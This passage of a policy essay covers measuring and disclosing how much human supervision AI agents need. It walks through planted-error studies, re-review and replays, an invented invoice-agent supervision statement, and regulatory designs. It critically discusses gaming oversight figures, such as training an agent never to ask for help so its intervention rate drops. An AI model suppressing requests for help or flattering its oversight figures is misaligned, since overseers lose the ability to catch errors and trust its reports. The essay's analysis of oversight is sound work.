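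Securities law also protects only investors, who are just some of the people who would use a supervision statement. Customers have separate protection from the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans deceptive business practices. But a pharmacist whose employer gives her too little time to check the program's entries hasn't bought anything from the developer, and neither has a pedestrian or a welfare claimant. They have no general right to the figure unless a specific rule helps them, as California's reporting duties might help the pedestrian.

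If companies have no duty to publish figures, laws against deception may even discourage them from doing so. A developer that publishes an intervention rate has to define it carefully, keep it up to date and defend it if a regulator objects. A competitor that only describes its agent as "designed to work with human oversight" takes much less legal risk, but its customers learn almost nothing about how much oversight they will have to provide.

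## How the figures could be measured honestly

A developer would have to run a study before it could publish figures on how much human supervision its system needs and defend them if a regulator or competitor challenged them. No agreed method exists, but airport security, software testing and medicine already use most of the techniques needed. This section's example is an invented agent that reads suppliers' invoices, matches each one with a purchase order and schedules the payment.

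### Setting up the study

Before the agent runs, the developer has to decide which tasks the figures will cover and what harm the supervision is supposed to prevent. For the invoice agent, the tasks are 10,000 invoices drawn at random from all those that eight customers received over three months, including blurred scans and bills in foreign currencies. The harm is a payment error, meaning money sent to the wrong account, in the wrong amount, or twice. A misspelt street name doesn't count. These decisions have to come first because anyone who has seen the results can usually find a reason to exclude the worst ones.

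Gaube and colleagues offer a template that helps with this step. It covers the task's goals and risks, the system's known failure modes, and the overseers' skills, authority and working constraints. When the researchers filled it in for a hiring system, they noticed that two people shared formal responsibility for oversight, so each might leave the work to the other.

The developer then defines what counts as an intervention and records three properties of each one:

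| Property | Categories | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Who starts it | Agent, operator, someone else | The agent asks which of two purchase orders applies |
| Kind | Answer, correction, halt, takeover | A clerk changes the bank account |
| Severity | Prevented the harm, prevented a lesser fault, made no difference | Without the change, the wrong supplier would have got the money |

The figures should record the severity of interventions separately, because some of the work people do for an agent is unnecessary. In *Human Interventions as Labels*, Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe (2026) gave five small language models requests such as shipping the draft addressed to Sam, when only one draft was addressed to him. Four of the five models asked a needless question in more than 80% of these cases. A person still has to answer these questions, so they belong in the count, but a developer could eliminate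 them without making the agent more accurate.

The count also needs a denominator that the developer can't easily inflate. Suppose the agent asks 300 questions over the 10,000 invoices and takes about 12 actions per invoice. That is 30 questions per 1,000 invoices but only 2.5 per 1,000 actions. A new version that split the work into smaller actions would seem to need less help, even if it asked just as many questions. Invoices are the better unit because their number doesn't depend on how the agent works. The denominator includes every invoice the agent starts. If the agent gives up on one, that counts as an intervention because a clerk has to take over.

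The operators must have the level of skill that will be listed in the statement. In the example, they are 25 accounts clerks with at least a year's experience and two hours' training on the agent, none employed by the developer. They work full shifts at an ordinary pace so that they get as tired as a customer's clerks would.

Finally, the study records time as well as counts. Zavattari and colleagues combine watching and intervening in a single burden score:

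burden = (tasks watched + 2 × interventions) ÷ all tasks

If an overseer watches 40 of 100 tasks and intervenes in ten, the burden is 0.6. If she watches only 20 and intervenes in five, it falls to 0.3 even though the agent hasn't changed, because the score leaves out failures in tasks she doesn't watch. The researchers therefore also report how many failures occurred when the overseer watched every task. The score also treats every intervention as twice the work of watching a task, although answering a question may take ten seconds and sorting out a double payment half an hour. Measuring minutes avoids this problem, and a working group at the seminar that Langer and colleagues organised proposed measuring time to resolution, along with the overseers' mental load.

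### Planting errors to find out how many people miss

The clerks' corrections show which errors they caught. To estimate needed supervision, the study also has to find out how many they missed, and one way to do that is to plant errors. In the example, the clerks review the 2,000 invoices about which the agent was least confident. The researchers mix in another 100, each with a payment error that they have put there themselves, and don't tell the clerks which these are. The clerks catch 62 of the planted errors and 31 real ones. If the two kinds are equally hard to spot, the clerks also caught about 62% of the real errors:

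real errors = 31 ÷ 0.62 = 50

So the clerks missed about 19 real errors. A sample of 100 planted errors gives only a rough catch rate, with a 95% confidence interval of about 52% to 71%. Across that range, the clerks could have missed anywhere from 13 to 28 real errors. The number they caught, 31, also depended partly on chance, which widens the range further.

Software testers have used this method since the 1970s. *Seeding/Tagging Estimation of Software Errors* (1977), a report that the Polytechnic Institute of New York produced for the US Air Force, traces it to the way biologists estimate fish and animal populations. The report also describes a version without planted bugs, in which two people search the same program separately and the overlap between their lists is used to estimate the total. In its example, a program has 100 bugs. The first person finds 20 and the second finds 25, including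 six that the first also found. The second person found 30% of the first person's bugs, so those 25 should be about 30% of the total, which gives an estimate of 83. Small studies of this kind are very sensitive to chance, since five shared bugs would have given the correct figure of 100 and four would have given 125.

Both versions assume that all the errors are equally hard to find, which is seldom true. When some errors are hard for everyone, both people find mostly the easy ones, their lists overlap a lot, and the estimate is too low. If the two people search in different ways, the estimate can be too high. Planted errors that are too easy to find also make the estimate too low. Suppose the clerks catch 62% of the planted errors but only 40% of the real ones. Then there were about 78 real errors, and the clerks missed 47 of them.

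A developer that plants crude errors, such as a bill for a hundred times the usual amount, will publish too high a catch rate because those errors are easy to spot. Planting the agent's own past mistakes would be more realistic, as long as the developer includes some that clerks originally missed. Using only the mistakes that clerks caught would again select the easy ones.

### What airports have learned from false threats

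Airport security is the best-studied case of planting errors in everyday work. A technique called threat image projection adds stored X-ray images of guns, knives and bombs to the images of some passengers' bags, usually 1% to 4% of the bags. When a screener reports a threat, the system reveals whether it was planted. If it was, the screener has to inspect the bag's image again without it. An invoice study needs a similar safeguard. The payment software must hold back every planted invoice, including those that the clerks approve.

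*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed almost 1.2 million of these tests, taken by 728 screeners at one European airport across four years. It compared the results with covert tests, in which people tried to get real prohibited items through in their bags. Screeners who caught more of the projected threats also caught more of the real items, but they did worse on the real items, finding 79% of them. Buser and colleagues warn against expecting a screener who scores 90% on projected images to find 90% of actual threats.

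Part of the reason may be that some of the false threats look fake. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, had 51 screeners rate a sample of 600 projected images, and estimated that 34% of such images were unrealistic in some way. In some, the weapon seemed to pass through another object, and others showed an implausible hiding place, such as a gun on top of a small purse. Screeners may also come to recognise images they have seen before. Scores at the airport that Buser and colleagues studied rose over the four years, and they couldn't tell how much of the rise came from familiarity rather than skill. A developer should therefore keep adding new planted errors and retire old ones.

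The airport data also show that about 100 planted errors per screener were enough for a first indication of who was better at the job, provided that the average screener missed more than a tenth of them. Buser and colleagues recommend a higher standard of reliability when a score has consequences for the person, such as compulsory retraining. Meeting that standard took between 159 and 324 planted errors per screener. With only four per clerk, the invoice study can estimate the catch rate of the whole group, but an employer shouldn't use it to rank the clerks.

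Planting errors can also change the behaviour it is meant to measure, because people miss more targets when targets are rare. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, asked students to look for a letter T among Ls, with a T in 10% of the displays. When the researchers added 50 displays that all contained a T, and showed the students afterwards where it had been, the students found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays too. In a second experiment with two kinds of target, how much the students improved at finding each kind depended on how often the researchers had planted it.

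In the invoice study, the planted errors raise the share of reviewed invoices with an error from 2.5% to about 7%, so the clerks may be more alert than they would be in ordinary work. The developer could plant errors less often, but the study would then take longer and cost more. Alternatively, customers could keep planting errors after the study, as airports do, so that clerks work under the same conditions as in the study. The EDPS describes the airport technique as a way to keep overseers of automated decisions alert, so continuing to plant errors might improve supervision as well as the figures.

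### Checking a random sample again

The planted errors provide no information about the 8,000 invoices that no clerk reviewed. Other people have to redo a random sample of those. They should be more expert than the clerks, take as long as they need, and reach their own answer before seeing anyone else's. The EDPS similarly recommends that, in some settings, pairs of reviewers judge a case in parallel, without knowing each other's decision, so that neither can sway the other.

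In the example, senior accountants redo 1,500 of the 8,000 invoices and find three payment errors. This suggests about 16 errors among all 8,000, with a 95% interval from 3 to 47. They also check the 36 corrections the clerks made to real invoices and find that five turned a right entry into a wrong one. Adding the 19 errors the clerks missed gives about 40 payment errors left after review, with a range of roughly 20 to 75.

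If the developer had promised at most 80 payment errors per 10,000 invoices, a review share of 20% would be enough, because even the upper end of the range is below 80. A smaller share might also meet the target, so the developer would try smaller shares too. It should choose the share on one set of cases and test it on another, as in the READY study of clinical audits.

The accountants can also test whether the planted errors were realistic. Suppose they redo 500 of the 2,000 invoices that the clerks reviewed. If the clerks really missed 19 errors, the accountants should find about five, a quarter of them. If they find 15 instead, the clerks probably missed about 60, and their catch rate for real errors was about 34%.

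Random samples can miss errors that are concentrated in a small group, as the EDPS points out. If 1% of the invoices come from one-person firms, a sample of 1,500 includes only about 15 invoices from such firms, and the accountants could easily miss every error that affects them. The developer can draw extra cases from groups like this, then give them less weight when it calculates the overall rate.

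### Replaying interventions

The severity of an intervention depends on what would have happened without it. Self-driving car companies used simulators to find this out. With a software agent, the developer can rerun the task itself. The developer saves a copy of everything available to the agent just before the intervention, restarts the agent from that copy without the person's help, and lets it finish in a test environment where no money moves. An agent can act differently each time, so the developer has to run this test several times for each intervention.

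Suppose the clerks halt the agent four times during the study. The developer reruns each case five times, and in two of the four cases at least one rerun ends in a payment error. The other two halts may have been unnecessary, but they still took up the clerks' time. The developer should therefore report all four halts and use the reruns only to reclassify them, noting that two may have prevented a payment error.

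Replays can go wrong if the test environment doesn't imitate everyone who might have reacted, such as a supplier who would have phoned about a strange email. The test software may also have faults. Zavattari and colleagues found that for one model, their software failed to stop at the end of a reply and joined a stray word to the answer. It then misread the answers, which made the original model look worse than it was and every attempted improvement look better. They noticed because they first checked that the unaltered model behaved as it had when they collected their data. A developer could make a similar check by replaying some interventions with the person's help included. If those reruns usually end differently from the original runs, the reruns without help aren't reliable either.

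### How much a count can prove

A study may find no failures at all, and how much that proves depends on the number of tasks. If the true failure rate is p, the chance that n independent tasks all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, solving the equation for a small p gives a simple rule:

upper bound ≈ 3 ÷ n

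| Tasks without a failure | 95% upper bound | Failures this would allow in a million tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |

A record of 300 flawless tasks is compatible with 10,000 failures in a million tasks, so it would not justify a developer's advertising that its agent never fails.

Medical researchers use the same rule for side effects. When a report says a treatment caused none, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they followed, and for how long. For AI agents, the catch rate measures how thoroughly failures were looked for. If clerks notice only 62% of failures, then after 300 tasks without a noticed failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 1.6% instead of 1%.

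The tasks also have to be independent. Suppose the 300 invoices come from 30 suppliers, and the agent gets either all of a supplier's invoices right or all of them wrong. The study then has only 30 independent trials, and the upper bound is about 10%.

Customers' complaints can't replace a study of how often an agent makes errors. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulatory guidance advises drug companies not to estimate how common a side effect is from the reports people happen to send in. Complaints about an agent are also only what people happen to send in, and customers can't complain about errors they haven't noticed.

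Small counts above zero need an interval as well. The clerks halted the agent four times in 10,000 invoices, which gives a 95% interval for the long-run rate of about 1 to 10 halts per 10,000. If a competitor reported eight halts in the same number of invoices, that would be only weak evidence that its agent needed halting more often. Two agents that needed halting equally often would produce a split at least as uneven as four and eight about 39% of the time.

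### When a figure expires

Supervision figures describe one version of a system, used by particular people with particular tools and tasks. A change in any of these can make the figures out of date. A new model may make fewer mistakes but have a lower catch rate, if the remaining mistakes are harder to notice. If an agent that could only schedule payments can now edit suppliers' bank details too, it can cause harm that the study did not cover. If a customer gives the work to less experienced clerks, or doubles their quota, the published catch rate no longer applies to that customer.

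A change in the tasks is probably the easiest to overlook, because nobody has touched the agent. In the example, the agent made about 66 payment errors before review, 50 in the reviewed invoices and 16 in the rest. Suppose 5% of the invoices were handwritten and the agent got 8% of those wrong, producing 40 of the 66 errors. A customer with 20% handwritten invoices would then have about 182 errors per 10,000 before review, nearly three times as many, and the statement's review share and hours would be wrong for that customer.

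A supervision statement should therefore give a version number, the conditions under which it is valid and an expiry date. Continuing to plant errors could alert customers to a change before that date, but only if the change is large. With 100 planted errors per quarter, a drop in the catch rate of less than about 13 percentage points would be hard to tell from chance.

### How a developer could flatter its figures

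A developer could follow this procedure and still mislead its customers by running several studies and publishing only the best. If the true catch rate is 62% and the developer runs five studies with 100 planted errors each, the highest result will be about 68% on average. The usual remedy in medicine is to register every trial publicly before it starts, so that others can ask what happened to any that go unpublished.

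Choosing easy tasks can have a larger effect. If the developer excluded handwritten invoices as illegible, it would find about 27 errors per 10,000 before review instead of 66. The exclusion might be sensible, because some customers never get handwritten invoices, but the statement would have to mention it prominently.

Expert operators also make the figures look better. The developer's own staff know where the agent tends to go wrong, so they would catch more errors in less time than a customer's clerks. The difference could be big, as it was between advanced programmers and beginners in the October 2026 experiment.

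### What an auditor would need to see

An outside auditor could detect most of these practices, but not from the published figures alone. She would need:

- the study plan, with proof of its date, and a list of every other study the developer began
- the complete record of tasks, including those that the agent abandoned and those that the developer excluded
- the log of interventions with their times, and each planted error with the clerk's response
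- the operators' qualifications, training, pay and quotas
- the exact version of the agent and the means to run it again

She should also draw the samples for re-review herself, since a developer that chose them could choose clean cases.

The EDPS recommends that audits of human oversight cover the people as well as the software. An auditor should ask how far operators depend on the system's output, whether they have enough time to intervene, and whether their employer encourages them to challenge it. The EDPS cites an external audit of Viogén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence. The audit found that police officers followed the system's recommendations in 95% of cases, which could reflect justified trust or inattention. Planting cases with wrong recommendations would help tell the two apart, because attentive officers would reject more of them.

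The invoices have to stay confidential because they belong to customers, and so do the planted errors, which are useless once operators have seen them. The results can be made public. One idea the EDPS discusses for making oversight more trustworthy is that institutions should publish the results of tests of how well their human oversight works.

### A sample supervision statement

The statement below gives the example's results. **The agent, the study and all the figures are invented.** The statement includes errors before and after review because the working group at the seminar suggested comparing a system's performance with and without oversight. Ranges are 95% intervals, and the range for errors after review is approximate.

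| Invented example | Invoice-processing agent, version 4.1 |
|---|---|
| Tasks covered | Reading supplier invoices, matching them with purchase orders, scheduling payments |
| Not covered | Editing suppliers' bank details; customers with more than 10% handwritten invoices |
| Harm to prevent | Paying the wrong account, the wrong amount, or twice |
| Target, set in advance | At most 80 payment errors per 10,000 invoices after review |
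| Study | 10,000 invoices drawn at random from eight customers, March to May 2026; 5% handwritten |
| Operators | 25 accounts clerks with at least a year's experience and two hours' training; none employed by the developer |
| Ways to intervene | Answer a question, correct an entry, halt the agent |
| Started by the agent | 300 questions (267 to 336) |
| Started by clerks | 36 corrections, five of them wrong; 4 halts (1 to 10) |
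| Replays without help | Payment error in at least one of five reruns for 90 of the 300 questions and 2 of the 4 halts |
| Review share | 20%, those with the lowest confidence; share chosen on 5,000 other invoices |
| Clerks' time per 10,000 invoices | 63 hours: 50 checking, 5 answering questions, 6 correcting, 2 dealing with halts |
| Catch rate | 62 of 100 planted errors (52% to 71%) |
| Check on the catch rate | Accountants redid 500 reviewed invoices and found 6 missed errors; the catch rate predicted 5 |
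| Invoices nobody reviewed | 3 errors in a random sample of 1,500 |
| Payment errors per 10,000 | About 66 before review and 40 after it (20 to 75) |
| Known weakness | Errors were almost three times as common as in normal work, so clerks may catch fewer in ordinary use |
| Other studies | One, of version 4.0, with a catch rate of 58% |
| Audit | An outside firm drew the samples and saw all the records |
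| Expires | 30 June 2027, or with any new model, tool or permission |

A customer with 40,000 invoices a month could work out from this statement that it needs about 252 hours of clerks' time a month and should still expect about 160 payment errors. It could also see that the clerks spent 56 hours checking and correcting to reduce errors by 26. That is more than two hours per error, which is a good use of their time if a typical error costs thousands of euros but not if it costs twenty.

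## The case for and against requiring disclosure

No general law requires developers to run a study like the hypothetical one of the invoice agent, or to publish the results if they do. The case for requiring disclosure is that buyers, deployers and bystanders can find out little on their own about how much supervision a system needs.

A buyer can try a system before paying for it, but a trial reveals only part of the burden of supervising it. If the hospital tried program A for a week, it would learn how long pharmacists spend reading letters, but not how many wrong doses they missed. To find that out, the hospital would have to plant errors and have experts review the letters a second time. Mitchell and colleagues argue that most deployers can't afford to thoroughly test agents that work in many steps.

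Having every buyer repeat the same tests would also be wasteful. In the invoice example, clerks worked for 63 hours and accountants redid 2,000 invoices, which would take another 200 hours at six minutes each. If 200 customers each ran that study, they would spend over 50,000 hours learning what the developer could have found out for all of them in about 260 hours. Each customer also has a reason to wait for somebody else to run the study. *Disclosure* (Loewenstein, Sunstein and Golman, 2014) gives this free-rider problem as one reason markets supply too little information about products.

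A deployer that has bought an AI system has to assign people to check its output. If managers underestimate how long each check takes, they will probably set quotas too high, and reviewers will keep up by reading less. If the developer published the time a check takes, managers could still set bad quotas, but they could no longer claim that nobody knew how much time reviewers needed.

Bystanders are in the weakest position. Patients and pedestrians didn't choose the system and can't test it, and because they don't pay the developer, it loses no sales by leaving them uninformed.

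### Lemons, and why good developers might speak up

In *The Market for "Lemons"*, Akerlof (1970) explained what can happen when sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers don't. Owners of used cars know which ones are bad ("lemons"), but buyers can't tell, so they offer what an average car is worth. Owners of good cars won't sell at that price, so the average quality falls and buyers offer even less. In the extreme case nobody trades, even though buyers would have paid a fair price for a car they knew was good.

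The same could happen with two kinds of AI agent that have equal test scores. Suppose each does work worth €100,000 a year to a customer, but one needs €20,000 of checking and the other €70,000. After checking costs, they are worth €80,000 and €30,000. If half the agents on sale are of each kind and customers can't tell them apart, they will pay at most the average, €55,000. A developer that needs €60,000 to cover its costs for the better agent has to withdraw it, leaving customers with the worse one. The better agent stays on sale only if at least 60% of the agents on offer are of that kind.

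Real developers can also compete on test scores and reputation, so good ones may not leave the market. They are more likely to invest less in quality. Akerlof points out that when buyers judge sellers by their average quality, the reward for good quality goes mostly to the whole group. A developer that spent a year teaching its agent to mark doubtful entries would share the benefit with rivals that hadn't done the same.

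One solution is for the better developers to publish their figures. In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed that, under certain conditions, they would do this voluntarily and the others would have to follow. Imagine five developers whose agents need 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 hours of checking per 1,000 documents. Customers assume that any developer that doesn't publish needs the average, 50 hours, so the developers with 10 and 30 publish. The average among the rest is now 70, so the developer with 50 publishes too. That raises the average to 80, and the developer with 70 publishes. Customers can then infer that the last developer needs 90 hours, because it would have published a lower figure.

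In the lecture notes *Private Information, Adverse Selection and Market Failure*, Autor (2004) calls this result roughly the inverse of the lemons problem. Which of the two happens depends on whether sellers can prove their quality cheaply and credibly.

Economists use the term unravelling for a chain reaction in which the best company discloses its quality and the others follow, so that buyers don't assume the worst of them. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) reviews the evidence and finds that this often fails to happen. It didn't happen among the seven driverless car companies that Senator Markey questioned. None of them disclosed how often it needed remote help, not even the one that presumably needed it least.

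### Which assumptions fail

Unravelling requires sellers to know their own quality, and customers to know that they do. Many AI developers don't know how much supervision their systems need. Anthropic, for example, can't see whether its business customers' staff review the results. Ronald Dye, an accounting researcher, showed in 1985 that sellers with bad news can stay silent when customers can't tell them from sellers with no news. Suppose the example also included five developers that have never measured their agents, and that those agents also average 50 hours. After the developers with 10, 30 and 50 hours published, the silent ones would average about 59, so the developers with 70 and 90 hours would do better by staying silent.

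Customers also have to be able to trust what developers publish. Presto's "non-intervention" rate looked like voluntary disclosure by a good seller, but remote workers were taking the orders. A legal requirement would face the same problem. Loewenstein and colleagues argue that requiring sellers to disclose facts nobody can verify is useless, so a rule on supervision figures would need audits.

Proof also has to be cheap. In one of Autor's examples, buyers value each painting at 50% more than its seller does, and an appraisal costs $5,000. Sellers get a painting appraised only if it is worth at least $10,000 to them, because below that the fee exceeds the gain from the sale. Likewise, a developer with a few small customers might never recover the cost of a study, however good its agent is.

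Customers must also notice when a developer leaves this information out. There is currently no standard unit for it, and a customer who has never seen a review share is unlikely to think less of a developer for not publishing one. Finally, the mechanism depends on what customers will pay, so even if it worked perfectly, it would produce the information customers want, which may not be what a pedestrian needs.

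Regulators could fix several of these problems by choosing a unit for supervision, requiring developers to measure it, and giving auditors access. A warranty might serve some of the same purposes without disclosure, since a developer with a reliable agent could offer to pay for every wrong payment. But Dranove and Jin note that warranties often cover only narrow failures, such as a product that stops working. The developer and the customer would also argue about whether the clerk supervising the agent should have caught the error.

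### Commercial secrecy

In its reply to Senator Markey, Waymo argues that publishing how often its cars request help would give competitors insight into its engineering progress and growth plans. This argument combines two kinds of harm to Waymo. Competitors might learn how to build a better car, which is a legitimate reason for secrecy. Customers and cities might also learn that the cars need more help than they had assumed, but informing them is the purpose of disclosure.

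How much a competitor could learn depends on how detailed the disclosure is. A quarterly rate for the whole fleet would add fairly little to the fleet size, mileage and staffing figures that Waymo has already published. Rates by city, hour and cause would reveal much more about where the software performs poorly. Some details should stay secret to protect everyone. If the developer of the invoice agent published the rule that decides which invoices nobody reads, a fraudster could use it to write invoices that avoid human review.

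Developers can share information with some outsiders while keeping it from competitors. In 2025 Waymo let TÜV SÜD, a German testing company, audit its remote assistance against an industry guideline. The audit included a visit of several days to an operations centre. It didn't lead Waymo to publish a request rate, but an auditor with that much access could presumably have checked one. Aurora and Tesla also offered to discuss withheld details with the senator privately. The secrecy objection therefore applies mainly to publishing figures, and much less to giving them to a regulator or to a buyer who has signed a confidentiality agreement.

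### Figures that mislead or go out of date

May Mobility was right that companies' request rates aren't comparable without a standard. But no single company can create one, so its objection is also an argument for a regulator to set one. Car manufacturers in the United States measure fuel economy and report it to the Environmental Protection Agency. Few drivers get exactly the official mileage, but buyers can compare cars because manufacturers all follow the same test procedures.

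A shared test for AI agents would need more protection against gaming. Dranove and Jin describe sellers who use private information to raise their ratings at consumers' expense. A developer that knew the test documents in advance could train its agent on them, so testers would have to keep some documents secret and replace them regularly.

May Mobility's other objection, that its rate changes too fast, is a serious problem for any figure that a developer measures only once, before launch. The invoice study used three months of invoices. If a developer changed its model every two months, a study that long would produce figures for a version it no longer sold. A product can also change without a new model, as Claude Code did when Anthropic made auto mode the default.

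Developers could reduce the problem by keeping a set of test cases and rerunning part of the study after each change. For products that change every few weeks, regular reports of the human hours spent per task would probably be more useful than a long study. Such reports can be useful even after the product has changed, just as investors still use quarterly accounts after the business has changed.

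### Pressure to stop asking for help

Requiring companies to publish a figure can change what they do, even if hardly anyone reads it. Loewenstein and colleagues conclude that disclosure often affects the companies that provide the information more than the people who receive it. For example, they expect calorie labels to change what restaurants sell more than what customers order. A developer that had to publish the hours people spend checking its system's work might put more effort into making errors easy to spot.

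But a developer required to disclose might also improve its figures in a harmful way. In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania began publishing each hospital's and surgeon's death rates for heart surgery. Dranove, Kessler and colleagues found in *Is More Information Better?* (2003) that surgeons and hospitals responded partly by choosing healthier patients, and that sicker patients did worse as a result.

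The easiest way for an AI agent to reduce the number of interventions is to stop asking questions. In the invented study, clerks spent about five hours answering the invoice agent's 300 questions, and 90 of the answers may have prevented a payment error, judging by the reruns. If the developer trained the agent never to ask, its request rate would fall to zero and clerks would save about 8% of their time, but roughly 18 to 90 invoices would go wrong before review, on top of the 66 that already do.

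Suppressing requests for help can also slow later improvement. Motional wrote in its reply that plans reviewed by its remote staff can become training data intended to reduce the need for help. Anthropic trains Claude to ask for clarification when a task is ambiguous and urges other developers to do the same. Ranking companies by how often their systems request help would penalise both for sensible practices.

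This objection rules out publishing request rates alone, but it is much weaker against a statement that must also include the errors left after review and the total human time. A customer with all three figures could see that the silent version of the invoice agent saves five hours but makes many more mistakes.

### What the developer and the deployer should each report

Anthropic argues that an agent's autonomy depends on the model, the user and the product, so tests before release can't fully measure it. A developer could reasonably object to being held responsible for a customer who gives reviewers 20 seconds per case.

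It doesn't have to, if each side reports what it controls:

| Subject | Developer | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Interventions | Rate on named tasks, with the ways to intervene | Rate in its own use |
| Error-catching | Review share, time per check and catch rate in a test | Time it allows, and its own staff's catch rate |
| Skill | Least skilled group that passed the test | Who does the work, and their training |
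| Changes | New models, tools and default settings | New quotas, staff and kinds of task |

The developer's column describes the supervision the system needs under stated conditions, and the deployer's column describes the supervision it actually gets. A regulator or a union could compare the two. If the developer's clerks took 90 seconds to check each invoice and the deployer allows 30, the developer's catch rate no longer applies, and the deployer has to show that its own arrangement works.

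A disclosure requirement would burden small developers more than large ones. A few hundred hours of work is trivial for a company like OpenAI but could be prohibitive for a firm of three people. Exempting every small developer would still be a poor solution, because the possible harm depends on what the system does, and a tiny firm could sell software that copies drug doses.

A better rule would let any developer write "not measured" and, following the default for American laboratory tests, require customers to assume that an expert has to check everything. A small developer could then sell its product honestly and pay for a study once it had enough customers to justify one. Regulators could also lower the cost of studies for everyone by maintaining shared test cases.

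### Blame and the operator

A developer could use a supervision statement to protect itself. Once it has told a customer that clerks must review a fifth of the invoices, it can blame a clerk for any wrong payment that gets through. Elish (2019) named this kind of misplaced blame in *Moral Crumple Zones*, after analysing several well-known accidents involving automated systems. A moral crumple zone is a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, although she had limited control over what it did. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. EPIC, a network of ethnographers who work in industry, explains in a summary of Elish's idea that the human in this case protects the machine.

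The fatal Uber crash in Tempe arguably fits this description. The safety driver was far from blameless, but Uber had designed her job. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber wasn't criminally liable, and she pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), published in July by the research institute Data & Society, extends Elish's argument to AI agents. Passi and Singh argue that developers and policymakers treat users as the safety mechanism without giving them the means to supervise. For example, when OpenAI introduced an agent in ChatGPT in 2025, it told users that they were "always in control" because they could interrupt it or take over at any time. Passi and Singh reply that a pause button helps only if the user can tell when to press it. They argue that users can intervene effectively only if they understand the system's limits, can see what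 it is doing, and have real control over it.

It can be hard to see what an agent is doing. In one example, a system of five cooperating agents had to find which two cities where US presidents were born are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages, and a user checking their work would have had to read 7,230 words.

Checking only the answer can fail too. Passi and Singh observed a biology laboratory where an agent had to calculate the average speed of a group of fruit flies. Its result was within the accepted range, but the researchers discovered that it had used one fly to represent the group and got close to the right answer by luck. A biologist who had to approve only the final number would have approved it, and her colleagues might later have blamed her for the bad method.

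Whether disclosure makes this worse depends on what the developer has to disclose. A sentence such as "a qualified person must verify all output" shifts responsibility to the operator without helping her, whereas a catch rate can protect her. In the invented study, experienced clerks missed 38 of 100 planted errors at about 90 seconds per invoice. The developer could hardly call a clerk negligent for missing one error under the same conditions if it had published that result.

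Legislators could add that publishing a statement doesn't by itself free a developer from liability for an error. One reason to do so is the moral licensing effect that Loewenstein and colleagues describe, in which advisers who have disclosed a conflict of interest may feel freer to pursue their own interests. A developer that has warned customers that its system needs a lot of supervision might likewise feel less need to reduce that burden.

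Passi and Singh want developers to make it easy to trace each part of an output to the steps that produced it. They also want deployers to assign supervision only to people with the time, training and authority to do it. An operator could use a supervision statement to show that she lacks these things, but the statement can't provide them.

### Does Anthropic's argument against approval rules apply?

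Anthropic opposes rules that require approval of every action, and argues more broadly that it is too early for governments to prescribe how people should interact with agents. It wants regulators to focus instead on whether people can monitor an agent effectively and step in.

The evidence on approval fatigue supports Anthropic's opposition to rules that require a person to approve each action, at least for coding. But Anthropic acknowledges that software is unusually easy to supervise, because people can test it and compare versions before release. In other fields, checking the work may take as much expertise as doing it. A rule that a person must approve every large payment could still be sensible.

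A disclosure rule can leave developers free to choose how they supervise their systems, so objections to mandating one form of supervision don't count against disclosure itself. A company could use approval prompts, a classifier or a daily review, as long as it reported how many serious errors remained and how much human work the supervision took. Applying Anthropic's own test, whether people can monitor and intervene effectively, requires the same evidence. Anthropic also urges developers to invest in monitoring their agents after release, but it does not propose requiring anyone to publish the results.

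The argument does apply to a badly designed disclosure rule. If developers had to report approvals per task, an agent that constantly asks for approval would look well supervised, while one in auto mode would look unsupervised. Developers might then add approval prompts that nobody reads.

### When people act on what companies disclose

In *Full Disclosure* (2007), the policy researchers Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil argued that transparency works when people use the disclosed information in their everyday decisions and companies respond to those decisions. Restaurants in Los Angeles, for example, display hygiene grades by the entrance. Diners see the grade and immediately understand it when they are choosing where to eat, and the owner knows they have seen it.

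The legal scholars Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider were much more pessimistic in *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2010), arguing that people mostly don't read what the law makes companies tell them and often can't use it when they do. Each new disclosure also competes for attention with the existing ones. According to Loewenstein and colleagues, Ben-Shahar and Schneider spent 12 pages listing American disclosure requirements, including one that funeral directors in California tell customers there is no evidence that a sealed casket will preserve a body.

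The two accounts are compatible, and together they suggest that supervision figures should go to buyers who already have to estimate staff costs. A hospital's purchasing department, for example, could use "50 hours of a pharmacist's time per 1,000 letters" directly in its estimate. A consumer downloading a chatbot would ignore a table like the one for the invoice agent, and so would most people if the developer put it on the 50th page of a system card.

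Experts can use disclosed figures to help people who would never read them. American employers must tell workers about hazardous chemicals. Loewenstein and colleagues cite a legal scholar's finding that this rule seems to affect employers' decisions more than workers'. It also seems to have more effect where a union can interpret the information and act on it. With figures on AI supervision, unions could challenge quotas, insurers could set premiums, and journalists could tell residents about a trial on their streets.

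### Four ways to require disclosure

A rule could send the figures to the public, to a regulator or to buyers, or could attach them to particular uses.

| Design | Who reports | Who checks | Objections it meets best | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public figures | Developer, and deployer where bystanders are at risk | Outside auditor | Blame shifting, because operators can cite the figures | Secrecy, misleading rankings |
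| Confidential reports | Company that runs the system | Regulator with access to records | Secrecy, misleading comparison | Buyers and operators learn nothing |
| Disclosure to buyers | Developer, before the sale | Buyer, through trials and audit rights | Deployer's control, ageing, most of the secrecy objection | Bystanders and small buyers |
| Labels for named high-risk uses | Developer, for each use | Regulator or approved laboratory, before the sale | Misleading comparison, cost to small developers | New and unlisted uses |

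Developers would have to report the remaining errors along with the interventions under any of the four designs, because changing the audience does not solve the problem of suppressed requests.

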